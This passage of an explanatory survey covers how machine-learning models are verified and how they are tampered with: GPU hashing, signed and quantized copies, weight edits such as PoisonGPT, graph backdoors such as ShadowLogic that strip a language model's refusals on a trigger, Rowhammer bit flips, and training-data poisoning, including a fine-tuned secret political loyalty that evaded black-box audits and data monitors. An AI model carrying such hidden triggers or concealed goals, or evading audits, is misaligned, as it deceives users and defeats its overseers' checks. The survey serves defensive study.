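The processor could hash faster than the data arrived, so hashing during the download added almost no time. A separate pass added almost 20 minutes because it had to reread the whole file from a slow disk. With a 14 GB file, much of which would still have been in memory, the separate pass took 13 seconds. At that rate, about 1 GB per second, 140 GB would take under two and a half minutes. The seven-minute estimate therefore applies to Dhekne's setup, not to large models in general.

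*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) concludes that hashing on ordinary processors is too slow for verification at every stage of a model's life. Kliukovkin's figures don't support this for downloads. The argument is stronger when a company repeatedly loads a model from fast local storage into its graphics processors (GPUs), because hashing may then be the slowest step.

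### Sentry: checking on the GPU

Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built *Sentry*, which hashes models and datasets on the GPU as they arrive. They assume that an attacker can alter a file on the hub, in transit or in the user's own storage, at any time before it reaches GPU memory. They also assume that the signing and verifying machines are secure and that the certificates are sound. Their threat model excludes an attacker who changes the weights in memory after the check.

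SHA-256 normally works through a file in order, so a GPU's thousands of parallel threads do little to speed it up. Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. The tree's root differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so the developer has to sign the root instead.

A model's layers are usually scattered across GPU memory. Copying them into one continuous area before hashing takes as much extra memory as the model itself. Hashing each layer separately avoids this and shows which layer has changed, but it is usually the slowest method. Sentry can also hash the layers where they are, using a table of their addresses. This was usually the fastest method, and it needed only 54 MB of extra memory for the 8,623 MB GPT2-XL model.

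Datasets need a different method because training programs shuffle their examples and often mix several sources. Sentry turns each example into a list of 32 numbers, called a digest, and adds the digests together position by position. Each number wraps round to zero at 65,536. For example, suppose three recipes have the digests (12, 90), (30, 25) and (70, 5), and numbers wrap round at 100. The total is (12, 20) whatever the order of the recipes, and removing a recipe only requires subtracting its digest. The method is secure only if nobody can find a different set of examples with the same total.

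Sentry keeps a separate total for each source and compares it with the total the source signed. The totals are complete only when the program has gone through the whole dataset, so the model may already have trained on the altered examples by the time a check fails. The developer would then have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry with ordinary Sigstore hashing, which took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL on a 64-core processor. With the layers hashed in place, Sentry was between 11 and 269 times faster, with the largest gain for SHA-3, a newer hash function. Modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256, so the gain for that function was smaller, at most 30-fold on the main test GPU and only 1.1-fold in the worst combination of model and method. The check's share of data-loading time fell from 41% to 13% with small batches of images and from 76% to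 5% with small batches of text.

These tests leave some doubt about how well Sentry would work on current systems. The largest model tested had 1.6 billion weights, which is small today. Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry partly for NVIDIA's direct route from storage to the GPU, but they tested that route in a compatibility mode that still passes data through main memory.

### Signed originals, unsigned copies

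Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy, often made by a third party, instead of the weights that the developer signed. Whoever makes the copy can sign it, but they could also add a backdoor during conversion and sign the result, so the signature doesn't prove that the copy was made faithfully. To check the conversion, a user has to repeat it and get exactly the same bytes.

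In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) investigated whether users could do this. Of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained a suitable file. For 148 of these, the original weights and any calibration data were available in principle. But none of the 198 recorded how the publisher had built the conversion program, including the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings, so by Liu and Tsai's standard outsiders could verify none of them.

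The missing details can change the weights. Liu and Tsai converted one model with the same release of llama.cpp, a conversion program, on an Apple computer and on a Linux machine with a different processor. The output differed in three of the four formats. The Apple build combined some multiplications and additions into a single step, which rounds the result once instead of twice, and the small rounding differences caused the program to use different scales for some blocks of weights. When they turned off the combined step, all four formats matched.

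The score of zero reflects poor records and doesn't mean that verification is impossible. Liu and Tsai chose four repositories that had published most of their inputs and tried to reproduce two files from each. The model cards alone were enough for only one of the eight files. Once they supplied the arithmetic setting and the publisher's choice of format for each tensor, they reproduced seven exactly. Publishers could easily record both details.

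Information about where models come from is also patchy. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a 2026 audit of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, found that the metadata listed a base model for 29.6% of them and any training dataset for only 7.1%. Some of the models with no base model listed may not have one. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that uploaders had left more than half of the fields for licence and method of reuse empty.

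Figures on signatures themselves are harder to find. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared the quantity and quality of signatures on Hugging Face with those on older software registries, but it predates OMS, so it can't show how widely OMS has been adopted.

### What official guidance recommends

The US National Security Agency published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in four other countries. The guidance advises organisations to hash every release of a model, store an encrypted copy in a tamper-proof archive, and keep the digests in a secure vault or a hardware device that guards keys. An intruder who can reach only the model then cannot change the digests used to check it.

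The NSA recommends using hashes to detect changes to training data in storage or transit, and digital signatures to authenticate approved revisions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that separate advice from the NSA and its allies on AI supply chains calls for organisations to quarantine and test outside data before using it.

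Industry groups give similar advice. The Coalition for Secure AI wants developers to sign each checkpoint and verify it before the next stage of training, and to keep a manifest of their data sources with digests. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends recording checksums of the approved weights after training and comparing them before deployment and at each update. It also suggests companies require signatures from their model suppliers.

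OWASP lists "targeted label" and "clean-label" attacks among those that comparing weights can detect. Both are forms of data poisoning, so the comparison cannot detect them if they happened before the developer recorded the first checksum.

### Signing does not vouch for the model

Signing did not prevent the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders put a backdoor into widely used network-management software. The software had a valid signature, and the backdoor went unnoticed for months. A signed model could also contain a backdoor, since a signature identifies the publisher but does not verify how the model behaves.

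The project's maintainers accept this. Google's announcement says that users can trust a signed model, assuming the training infrastructure "is trustworthy and not compromised". Pearcy, writing for HiddenLayer, cites the SolarWinds attack to argue that companies need to scan models as well as sign them. Scanning looks for malicious content, and the signature then shows that the model in use is the one that passed the scan. HiddenLayer sells a model scanner, so it has an interest in this answer, but the reasoning is sound. The protection depends on what the scanner can find, and malicious code in a model file is much easier to recognise than a backdoor spread across the weights.

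The maintainers also hope to extend signing to datasets and training records. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a full chain of this sort. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing. The version dated 31 March 2026 expired on 2 October.

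Under Sharif's scheme, the developer signs the root of a hash tree of the training documents, then a record of the weights that contains the digest of the data record. Further records cover any quantized copy, the deployment on a particular machine and each answer. An auditor could start from one answer and follow the digests back to the training data. For quantized copies, the auditor would also check that each layer's rounding errors are within set limits. Liu and Tsai warn that a small, targeted edit can evade this kind of check. Every signature uses ECDSA P-256, which Valsorda suspects is no longer safe. Sharif plans to add ML-DSA in a later version.

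The link between the data and the weights is the weakest in the chain. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that nobody can currently repeat a training run and get identical weights, so a matching digest can't show that a model came from the procedure in its signed record. A developer could sign a list of clean documents, train on a poisoned set and link that list to the record for the resulting model, and every signature and digest would still be valid. Unless trusted hardware monitored the training, the auditor has only the developer's word that the listed documents produced the weights.

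## Experiments that change weights or layers after release

Edits to a released model are easier to catch than a false training record, because users can compare digests. Users who skip that comparison have to judge the model by how well it handles ordinary inputs, and researchers have repeatedly shown that an intruder can add hidden behaviour while barely affecting that performance.

### Editing the weights

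Dumford and Scheirer attacked a face-verification system, in which a person shows their face and states a name, and a network decides whether the two match. They wanted the system to accept a particular impostor as a particular enrolled user. The impostor needs no sticker or disguise because their own face is the trigger.

The network was ResNet-50, which turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers. The system accepted a person if these numbers were close enough to the average for the person they claimed to be. Before the attack, it was right 88.7% of the time. A search program then added random amounts to 1% of the weights in the first layer, tested the result on about 10,000 images, and tried again with different amounts. It kept the version that accepted the impostor most often, provided that accuracy on everyone else fell by less than 1.5 percentage points, then repeated the process from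 that version on another 1% of the layer. The first layer of a standard ResNet-50 has 9,408 weights, so each step changed about 94 of the network's more than 20 million weights.

Dumford and Scheirer tried 150 pairs of impostor and target. For 38% of the pairs, the altered network accepted the impostor more than 15% of the time. For 15% of the pairs, the rate was at least 40%, and in a few cases it reached 75%. The search failed for most pairs, and a couple of hundred attempts took 12 to 18 hours. A patient attacker could still use it, and an accuracy test would probably miss the change. A SHA-256 digest of the file would reveal the change, and a per-tensor manifest would show that the first layer had changed. The weaknesses Dumford and Scheirer found in their own proposed hash check are unrelated to the size of the edit.

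In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security altered a language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon (*PoisonGPT*). The model was GPT-J-6B, which has six billion weights and was released by the open research group EleutherAI. They used an existing editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats a matrix of weights as a table linking inputs to outputs.

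The tiny network from the section on hashes shows the principle. Its first matrix turns the input (4, 1) into (4, 3). Suppose an intruder wants (4, 1) to give (4, 20) instead. Adding 4 and 1 to the second row does this:

```
before:   0.5    2          after:   0.5    2
          1     -1                   5      0
```

The input (1, −4) gives (−7.5, 5) both before and after the edit. The added numbers form a rank-one matrix, meaning every row is a multiple of one list, here (4, 1). Inputs at right angles to that list give the same result as before. Real inputs are rarely exactly at right angles to it, so ROME also uses statistics about typical inputs to limit side effects.

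Huynh and Hardouin compared the edited model with the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that their accuracy differed by 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit was hard to notice, since a false claim about the Moon is unlikely to affect a test of toxicity. They didn't report how often the model gave the false answer or whether it also got related facts wrong.

They uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but it didn't disclose that the model had been tampered with. The edited weights would not have matched a digest from the real EleutherAI, but they would have matched one posted on the fake page.

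ROME is one of several ways to edit what a language model knows. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of such editing, distinguishes methods that locate and change particular weights from methods that store the new facts in an external memory. Methods that use an external memory can leave the original weights unchanged, and a digest of those weights would still match, so the manifest has to include the memory as well.

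### Adding operations to the graph

An intruder can also leave the trained weights alone and add operations to the computation graph. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, did this with small image classifiers by adding a second path from the input image to a layer near the end of the network. One operation on this path responds to bright pixels and another to dark ones, and the path multiplies the two responses. The product is large only if bright and dark pixels occur in the same small patch, as in a 3 × 3 checkerboard. The network adds the product to its internal values, where it makes almost no difference for an ordinary picture but outweighs them if the checkerboard is present.

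They compared this backdoor with two that change the weights, one by poisoning the training data and the other by editing the weights directly. The task was to sort pictures into ten categories, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. They trained 50 models for each attack and chose the best one, as an attacker could.

| Backdoor | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy with the checkerboard |
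|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Added operations | 80.2% | 10.0% |

All three attacks worked, but the added operations were much harder to remove. When the victim retrained the network from scratch on photographs of 12 celebrities, the two weight-based backdoors disappeared. The architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to chance, and in one example the network labelled every triggered photograph as Will Smith. A digest of the weights cannot detect this backdoor, because the retrained weights are new and the victim has no earlier reference for them. The victim would find the extra path only by comparing the model's code or graph with a clean version.

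With this design, the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the network gives, because the added signal affects all the categories alike. The design also needs a path from input to output without trainable weights, since training could otherwise cancel the signal. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture that has such a path. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that no mainstream benchmark contains models with labelled structural backdoors, so it is hard to know how well detectors would do in general.

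Later attacks gave the intruder control over the output. ShadowLogic, a technique announced in October 2024, adds operations to a finished model's graph without retraining (HiddenLayer, 2024). In the company's demonstrations, an image classifier labeled any image with a red square in the corner as a tench, a kind of fish. An object detector stopped reporting a person whenever a cup was also in view, so the trigger was an ordinary object rather than a doctored image. Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, produced a fixed sentence after a trigger word. The demonstrations were individual examples and did not measure success rates.

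The 2025 paper *ShadowLogic* measured a more serious effect, the removal of a language model's refusals. The researchers ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through a model, averaged the internal values for each group, and used the difference as a direction associated with refusing. They stored this direction in the graph, along with operations that use it to suppress refusals when a trigger phrase appears. The attack's success rate on harmful requests rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 mini and 70% for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Answers took about 1.2% longer, or 5 milliseconds in 400. The researchers gave no benchmark scores for ordinary prompts and said only that the answers looked the same. This is expected, because the added operations pass the original values through when the trigger is absent.

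Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, compared a graph backdoor with one made by fine-tuning. They used a small network that decides whether a camera picture contains a person, and each backdoor was meant to make it miss people when a red square was present. They then fine-tuned both versions on clean pictures, as a customer might.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Backdoor success with the red square |
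|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.8% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuned backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Ring and Divyanshu say that clean fine-tuning more than halved the second backdoor's success. Their figures suggest that it removed the backdoor completely, because the original network already gave the attacker's preferred answer for 36.2% of these pictures. The comparison also favours the graph method, because their fine-tuned backdoor lowered ordinary accuracy by more than nine points, while Dumford and Scheirer's weight edits lowered it by less than 1.5 points.

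The graph backdoor also kept working after conversion from PyTorch to ONNX and from ONNX to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for fast inference. To find it by comparing digests after a conversion, a user would need a clean original converted in exactly the same way.

### Hidden steering in vision-language models

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, applied the idea to larger models that handle both pictures and text. At one layer, they replaced the model's internal values φ(x) for an input x with

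φ(x) + s·T(x).

T(x) is 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and s is a vector that pushes the model towards a chosen behaviour. Without the trigger, the added term is zero, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

With the trigger, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B refused every harmless question in two test sets, and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B refused at least 98.7% of them. Another version of the backdoor made both models label every harmful picture as harmless. In the image generator FLUX-1, the trigger was a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o". It raised the share of pictures showing violence from 0% to 91% for a large set of everyday captions.

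Briglia and colleagues also tested whether people could find the added code. They gave 14 machine-learning practitioners a clean and a backdoored model definition for each of two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The participants, who were not told about the backdoors, had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred. Eight preferred the backdoored version of Qwen3-VL, ten preferred the backdoored version of BLIP, and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL and nobody found the one in BLIP. The group was small and the time short, but the participants had only four files to read, and the added code made up 1% to 1.5% of a file. In a real repository, they would first have to find the right file.

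Better results came from a detector that learns how a model's internal values normally change from one layer to the next and flags inputs that break the pattern. In the refusal test, it caught all 500 triggered prompts and falsely flagged 2.6% of clean ones. In an image-search test, it caught 92.4% of triggered queries and falsely flagged 9.9% of clean ones. It can detect a trigger only when somebody uses it, so it can't rule out tampering before a model is released.

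### Which digests change

Comparing digests would have found the added code without any of this effort, if the user had a clean reference and hashed more than the weights. ShadowLogic changes the digest of a complete ONNX file but not that of the trained weights. Large ONNX models often keep their weights in a separate file, and a user who hashed only that file would miss the change.

A tensor manifest can also reveal these attacks, because the model has to store the steering numbers somewhere. Briglia and colleagues saved them in a buffer, an array that PyTorch stores with the weights but doesn't train. The buffer would add a row to a manifest of everything in the weights file, but not to one limited to trainable weights. ShadowLogic stores its direction as a constant in the graph, and only some tools list such constants with the tensors.

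The table assumes that an intruder adds each change to a finished model whose clean digests the user already has.

| Change | Digest of the trained weights | Digests of all stored tensors | Digest of weights and graph or model code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited weights (Dumford and Scheirer; Huynh and Hardouin) | Differs | Differ | Differs |
| Checkerboard detector (Bober-Irizar and colleagues) | Matches | Match | Differs |
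| Removal of refusals (*ShadowLogic*) | Matches | Differ if the tool lists the graph's constants | Differs |
| Steering numbers in a buffer (Briglia and colleagues) | Matches | Differ | Differs |

### Weights that change after the check

All these digests are computed from files, so they don't detect changes to the copy of the weights in memory. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Hashing the weights as they load onto the GPU, as Sentry does, closes the gap up to that point, but the model may then run for weeks without another check.

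An attacker can exploit that period with Rowhammer, a technique for changing memory that the attacker has no permission to write to. Memory chips hold bits as electric charge in tightly packed rows, and reading some rows very rapidly can flip bits in a neighbouring row. The attacker needs to run a program on the same machine, for instance as another customer of a shared cloud server.

The damage depends on which bit flips. In the tiny network, flipping the lowest bit of the weight 0.5 had no effect on the output for inputs 4 and 1. Other bits of the same weight matter far more:

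```
3F000000   0.5             original
3F000001   0.50000006      lowest bit flipped
3F800000   1               lowest exponent bit flipped
7F000000   1.7 × 10^38     highest exponent bit flipped
```

Researchers have reduced the number of flips that a backdoor needs. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), two early attacks on a small image classifier needed 84 and 12 flips, and a later one, OneFlip, needed only one in the entire model. *BridgeHammer* (2026) reports that one flip is enough only for some models.

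*ROBBIN* also explains why these counts make the attacks look easier than they are. Most earlier designs assumed that an attacker can flip any bit, but each memory chip has its own pattern of weak cells. Hammering a row may also flip bits the attacker wanted to leave alone, and one unwanted flip in a sign or exponent can ruin the model, which the owner would notice. Published success rates therefore tend to describe a lucky result on a single device. *ROBBIN* looks for ways to plan a backdoor around a particular chip's weak cells, which would remove some of these obstacles.

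Until recently these attacks targeted the main memory of ordinary processors, while large models run on GPUs. *GPUHammer* (2025) flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out, and used the flips to reduce the accuracy of models. *GPUThor* (2026) produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks. NVIDIA mainly recommends error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair isolated errors, but *GPUThor* reports that this is not a secure defence. *BridgeHammer* targets chips whose processor and built-in GPU share memory, so a flip on the processor's side also reaches the weights that the GPU uses.

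The natural defence is to hash the weights again while they are in memory, for example by repeating Sentry's in-place hashing at intervals. Weights shouldn't change while a model answers questions, so a mismatch would always mean a fault or an attack, and the operator could reload the affected layer from the verified file. Checking continuously in small portions would spread the work over time. At one gigabyte per second, checking a 140 GB model would take 140 seconds, and a flipped bit would go unnoticed for 70 seconds on average, during which a busy service could give many answers.

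### Similarity hashes

Unlike an exact digest, a similarity hash can show that a fine-tuned model is related to the original. Yang and Chen (2025), in *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping*, designed one hash for recognising copies of image models and another for locating tampering.

The first hash uses only the largest sixteenth of the weights. It cuts them into segments and computes the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) of each segment. It then combines these statistics with the number and relative sizes of the layers to produce a 484-bit hash. Two models count as relatives if the weighted share of bits that differ is below 0.32. Eight models with different architectures were all at least 0.348 apart. Fine-tuned copies stayed below the threshold, as did copies with fewer than 70% of the weights in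 the target layers pruned. Hashing a model took about one second.

A hash that still matches a fine-tuned copy is useful for finding stolen models, but it would almost certainly fail to detect a face-recognition backdoor that alters only a few weights.

The second hash divides the weights into 450 blocks, or 100 for the two smallest models, and calculates the average weight in each. It then puts each average through 100 rounds of a chaotic formula, which turns tiny differences into large ones. Yang and Chen added random noise to between 10% and 50% of the parameters. The method correctly identified 99.6% to 100% of the altered blocks, compared with 31% to 95% without the chaotic formula.

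These figures give little evidence of how well the method would detect a careful intruder's changes. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, which is large for the weights of many networks, and the tests included no small, targeted edits. An intruder could also change the model without changing a block's true average by swapping two unequal weights within the block. Two computers that add up the same weights in a different order can get averages that differ in the last digit, and the chaotic formula would magnify that difference into a false alarm. Yang and Chen give no false-alarm rate for locating tampering. A manifest of SHA-256 digests locates changed tensors without either problem.

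### Behavioural fingerprints

Sometimes the user can't read the weights because the model is sealed inside a device or runs on somebody else's server. A behavioural fingerprint needs only the model's outputs. The owner records the outputs for a secret set of inputs before release, then runs the same inputs later and compares the results.

The earlier paper *TamperNN* calls these inputs markers and assumes that the model returns only a label, such as "7" for a handwritten digit. If each marker has probability p of changing its label after an attack, and the markers behave independently, then s markers detect the attack with probability

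1 − (1 − p)^s.

Ordinary test images make poor markers because few of them change label when a model is tampered with. After an attack that planted a backdoor in a digit classifier, only 5.2% changed label, so checking ten images would detect the attack 42% of the time. About 45.6% of images made of random black and white pixels changed label, which raises the chance of detection with ten markers to 99.8%. Training puts little constraint on how a network labels such images, so even a small change to the weights can alter the label. Another method alters real images until they are almost on the border between two labels. In the best case, about 86% of these changed label after an attack.

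This test has no false alarms if the original model always gives the same answer to the same input, but it misses small edits. *TamperNN* reports that setting all weights smaller than 0.004 to zero in one network changed its accuracy by 0.02 percentage points and changed none of the 100 markers. The smallest edits also went undetected on five larger image networks, with 4 million to 144 million weights. The markers would miss ShadowLogic unless the owner happened to include its trigger, because the added operations do nothing without the trigger and every marker would get its original label.

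The test becomes more sensitive if the model returns exact numbers instead of labels. The owner can then pick "sensitive samples", which are inputs whose outputs change most when a weight changes. In the tiny network, the inputs 4 and 1 gave exactly 14 before and after the lowest bit of the first weight flipped. With the inputs −4 and 1.5, the same flip lowers the output from 2 to about 1.99999976. If the service rounded its outputs to two decimals, neither pair would reveal the change.

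Another option is to test every answer. *CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) does this to detect whether an untrusted device ran a model or made up the result. A small network predicts a 64-bit code for the output from the input alone, and the owner compares it with the code of the output that the device returned. The owner also retrains the model's last layer to produce 100 numbers, and 30 overlapping groups of these numbers each vote on the answer. The owner keeps the groups secret from the device, so if the device alters the result, the votes are likely to disagree.

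Comiter and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that the check ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random honest answer. Guessing would score 0.5. CheckNet scored 0.98 to 0.99 for made-up results and 0.95 to 0.97 for altered ones, but only 0.87 to 0.88 for genuine results that belonged to a different input, because the votes agree and only the 64-bit code can reveal the mismatch. They didn't test a device that faithfully runs a backdoored model. Its votes would probably agree too, so detection would again depend on the code, which, unlike a set of markers, at least applies to the answer in which the backdoor is active.

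Language models that customers query through an API, by sending questions to a company's server, are harder to test. The provider could replace the advertised model with a cheaper one, but a different answer doesn't prove this, because the genuine model may also word its answer differently each time. The tester therefore has to compare how often each answer occurs. Suppose the genuine model recommends pancakes in 60% of its answers to a question and the substitute does so in 50%. To detect the difference 80% of the time, while wrongly accusing 5% of honest providers, the tester needs about 390 answers from each model. If the substitute's rate is 59%, the tester needs nearly 38,000 from each.

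A difference in answers wouldn't prove tampering, because a provider may have quantized the genuine model or changed its settings. A dishonest provider who recognises the test questions can also avoid detection by sending them to the genuine model and everything else to a substitute.

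## Experiments that tamper with training data

A user can detect an edit to a finished model by checking its weights against a digest recorded before the edit. With data tampering, the weights already contain the harmful behaviour when the developer records the first digest, so the finished model matches that digest.

Hashing the model during training doesn't help, because the weights change at every step and, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, there is no stable reference to compare them with. The developer has to examine the data, protect it, or check the training run itself.

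### Poisoning data on the open web

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether an outsider could do so. Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because distributing the pictures would be expensive or legally risky. Each user downloads the pictures from the original sites. When a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and choose what later users download from it.

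Carlini and colleagues estimated that in 2023 an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) by buying $60 worth of expired domains. They bought a few expired domains themselves, returned an error message in place of each image, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

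To measure the effect of tampering with training data, researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on the result. The model mislabeled the targeted picture in 60% of trials. In a second test, their attempts to make a safety filter classify a chosen picture as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also searched two of the datasets they studied for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

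Wikipedia has a different weakness. Developers train on periodic snapshots of it, and a malicious edit captured in a snapshot stays there after editors correct the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. They made no edits, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure. They suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day to add trusted moderators' corrections.

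### The 250-document result

Researchers used to express the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, which few attackers could plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this share. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

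One experiment used language models of four sizes, trained from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and on double the usual amount of text. Three runs of every combination produced 72 models in total. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger `<SUDO>`, then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

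They measured the effect by perplexity, which is low for fluent text and high for random text. They gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. A rise of 50 already meant visibly worse text. The last column below gives approximate values from Anthropic's chart.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share of 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
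|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size.

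Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-weight model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

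The figure of 250 applies to a very simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the dataset, since someone who could guarantee that one web page is included could make that page longer.

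Developers also filter their data. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would need to plant 287 million tokens. A model with five trillion weights might learn from 100 trillion tokens, of which this is only 0.00029%. They conclude that even an extraordinarily accurate filter lets through enough to compromise a model. But Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the share is the wrong measure, because the filter would force the attacker to plant 250,000 documents instead of 250, which is a serious obstacle. A better reason to doubt filters is that an attacker can design text to pass them, and the 99.9% figure then no longer applies. Filters also reject clean text, and wrongly removing 1% of a 100-trillion-token dataset would discard a trillion tokens.

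### Training a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried a more complicated behaviour. They wanted a model to encourage users to commit extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when a user had already expressed extreme views in that politician's favour. Otherwise, it was to act as a normal assistant.

They fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on about 60,000 artificial conversations. Some of these taught the model to refuse if the user's views were not extreme or were about a different politician. In new conversations that met the conditions, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about another politician.

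Lamerton and Roger then diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and trained three more models, each with seven billion weights. To test whether a developer could find the poison in the data, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate how worrying each was from 1 to 5. They also audited the finished models by questioning them, without looking at the weights.

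| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty shown when the conditions were met | Conversations rated 5 that were poisoned | Automated audits that brought out the loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 | 0 of 100 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 | 3 of 100 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 | 0 of 100 |

The differences in the second column are within sampling error, so dilution did not clearly weaken the attack. This fits the finding that the share of poisoned data matters little. But Lamerton and Roger showed each model about 48,000 poisoned examples and changed only the amount of clean data, so the result doesn't mean that a few documents would have been enough. In a separate run, they trained a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed reply. It worked every time after 896 examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000. More complicated behaviour therefore seems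 to need far more poisoned examples, at least in fine-tuning.

Lamerton and Roger regard the monitoring results as encouraging because one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. The figures are less encouraging for large datasets. In each sample of 100, two clean conversations got the top rating, and the share of alarms that were correct fell from 71% to 33% because there was less poison to find. If the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of a million clean conversations, staff would have 20,000 false alarms to read. The samples are too small to establish a reliable rate, but even a much lower rate would make a few hundred poisoned documents hard to find.

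The audits did worse. Lamerton and Roger used five fixed techniques, which included asking the model directly about its loyalties and writing the start of its answer. None worked on any model when the auditor did not know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew the name, the best technique exposed the original models in up to 17% of attempts and the diluted ones in about 3%. They also used Petri, a program that holds whole conversations with a model. Its three successes in the table all came when it was given both the politician's name and the conditions that triggered the loyalty.

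The loyalty was hard to find partly because it was fragile. Lamerton and Roger report that it often failed to appear in unfamiliar conversations, which would also have limited the harm it could do. They think an attacker with better data could make it more reliable.

### What a digest of the data can show

Carlini and colleagues proposed a simple defence against changed pictures. The dataset's maintainer publishes a SHA-256 digest of each picture, and the user's download program discards any picture that doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets adopted the idea, and Carlini and colleagues added the check to the most popular download program.

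The check also discards many harmless pictures, because resizing or re-encoding a picture changes its digest. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. A user who discarded every mismatch would have lost 62% of the surviving pictures. A similarity hash would accept more of them, but attackers can alter a picture without changing its similarity hash much.

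A digest also can't tell whether the original file was safe. Suppose a reviewer at the cooking company approves three files on Monday and records their digests, and training starts on Friday:

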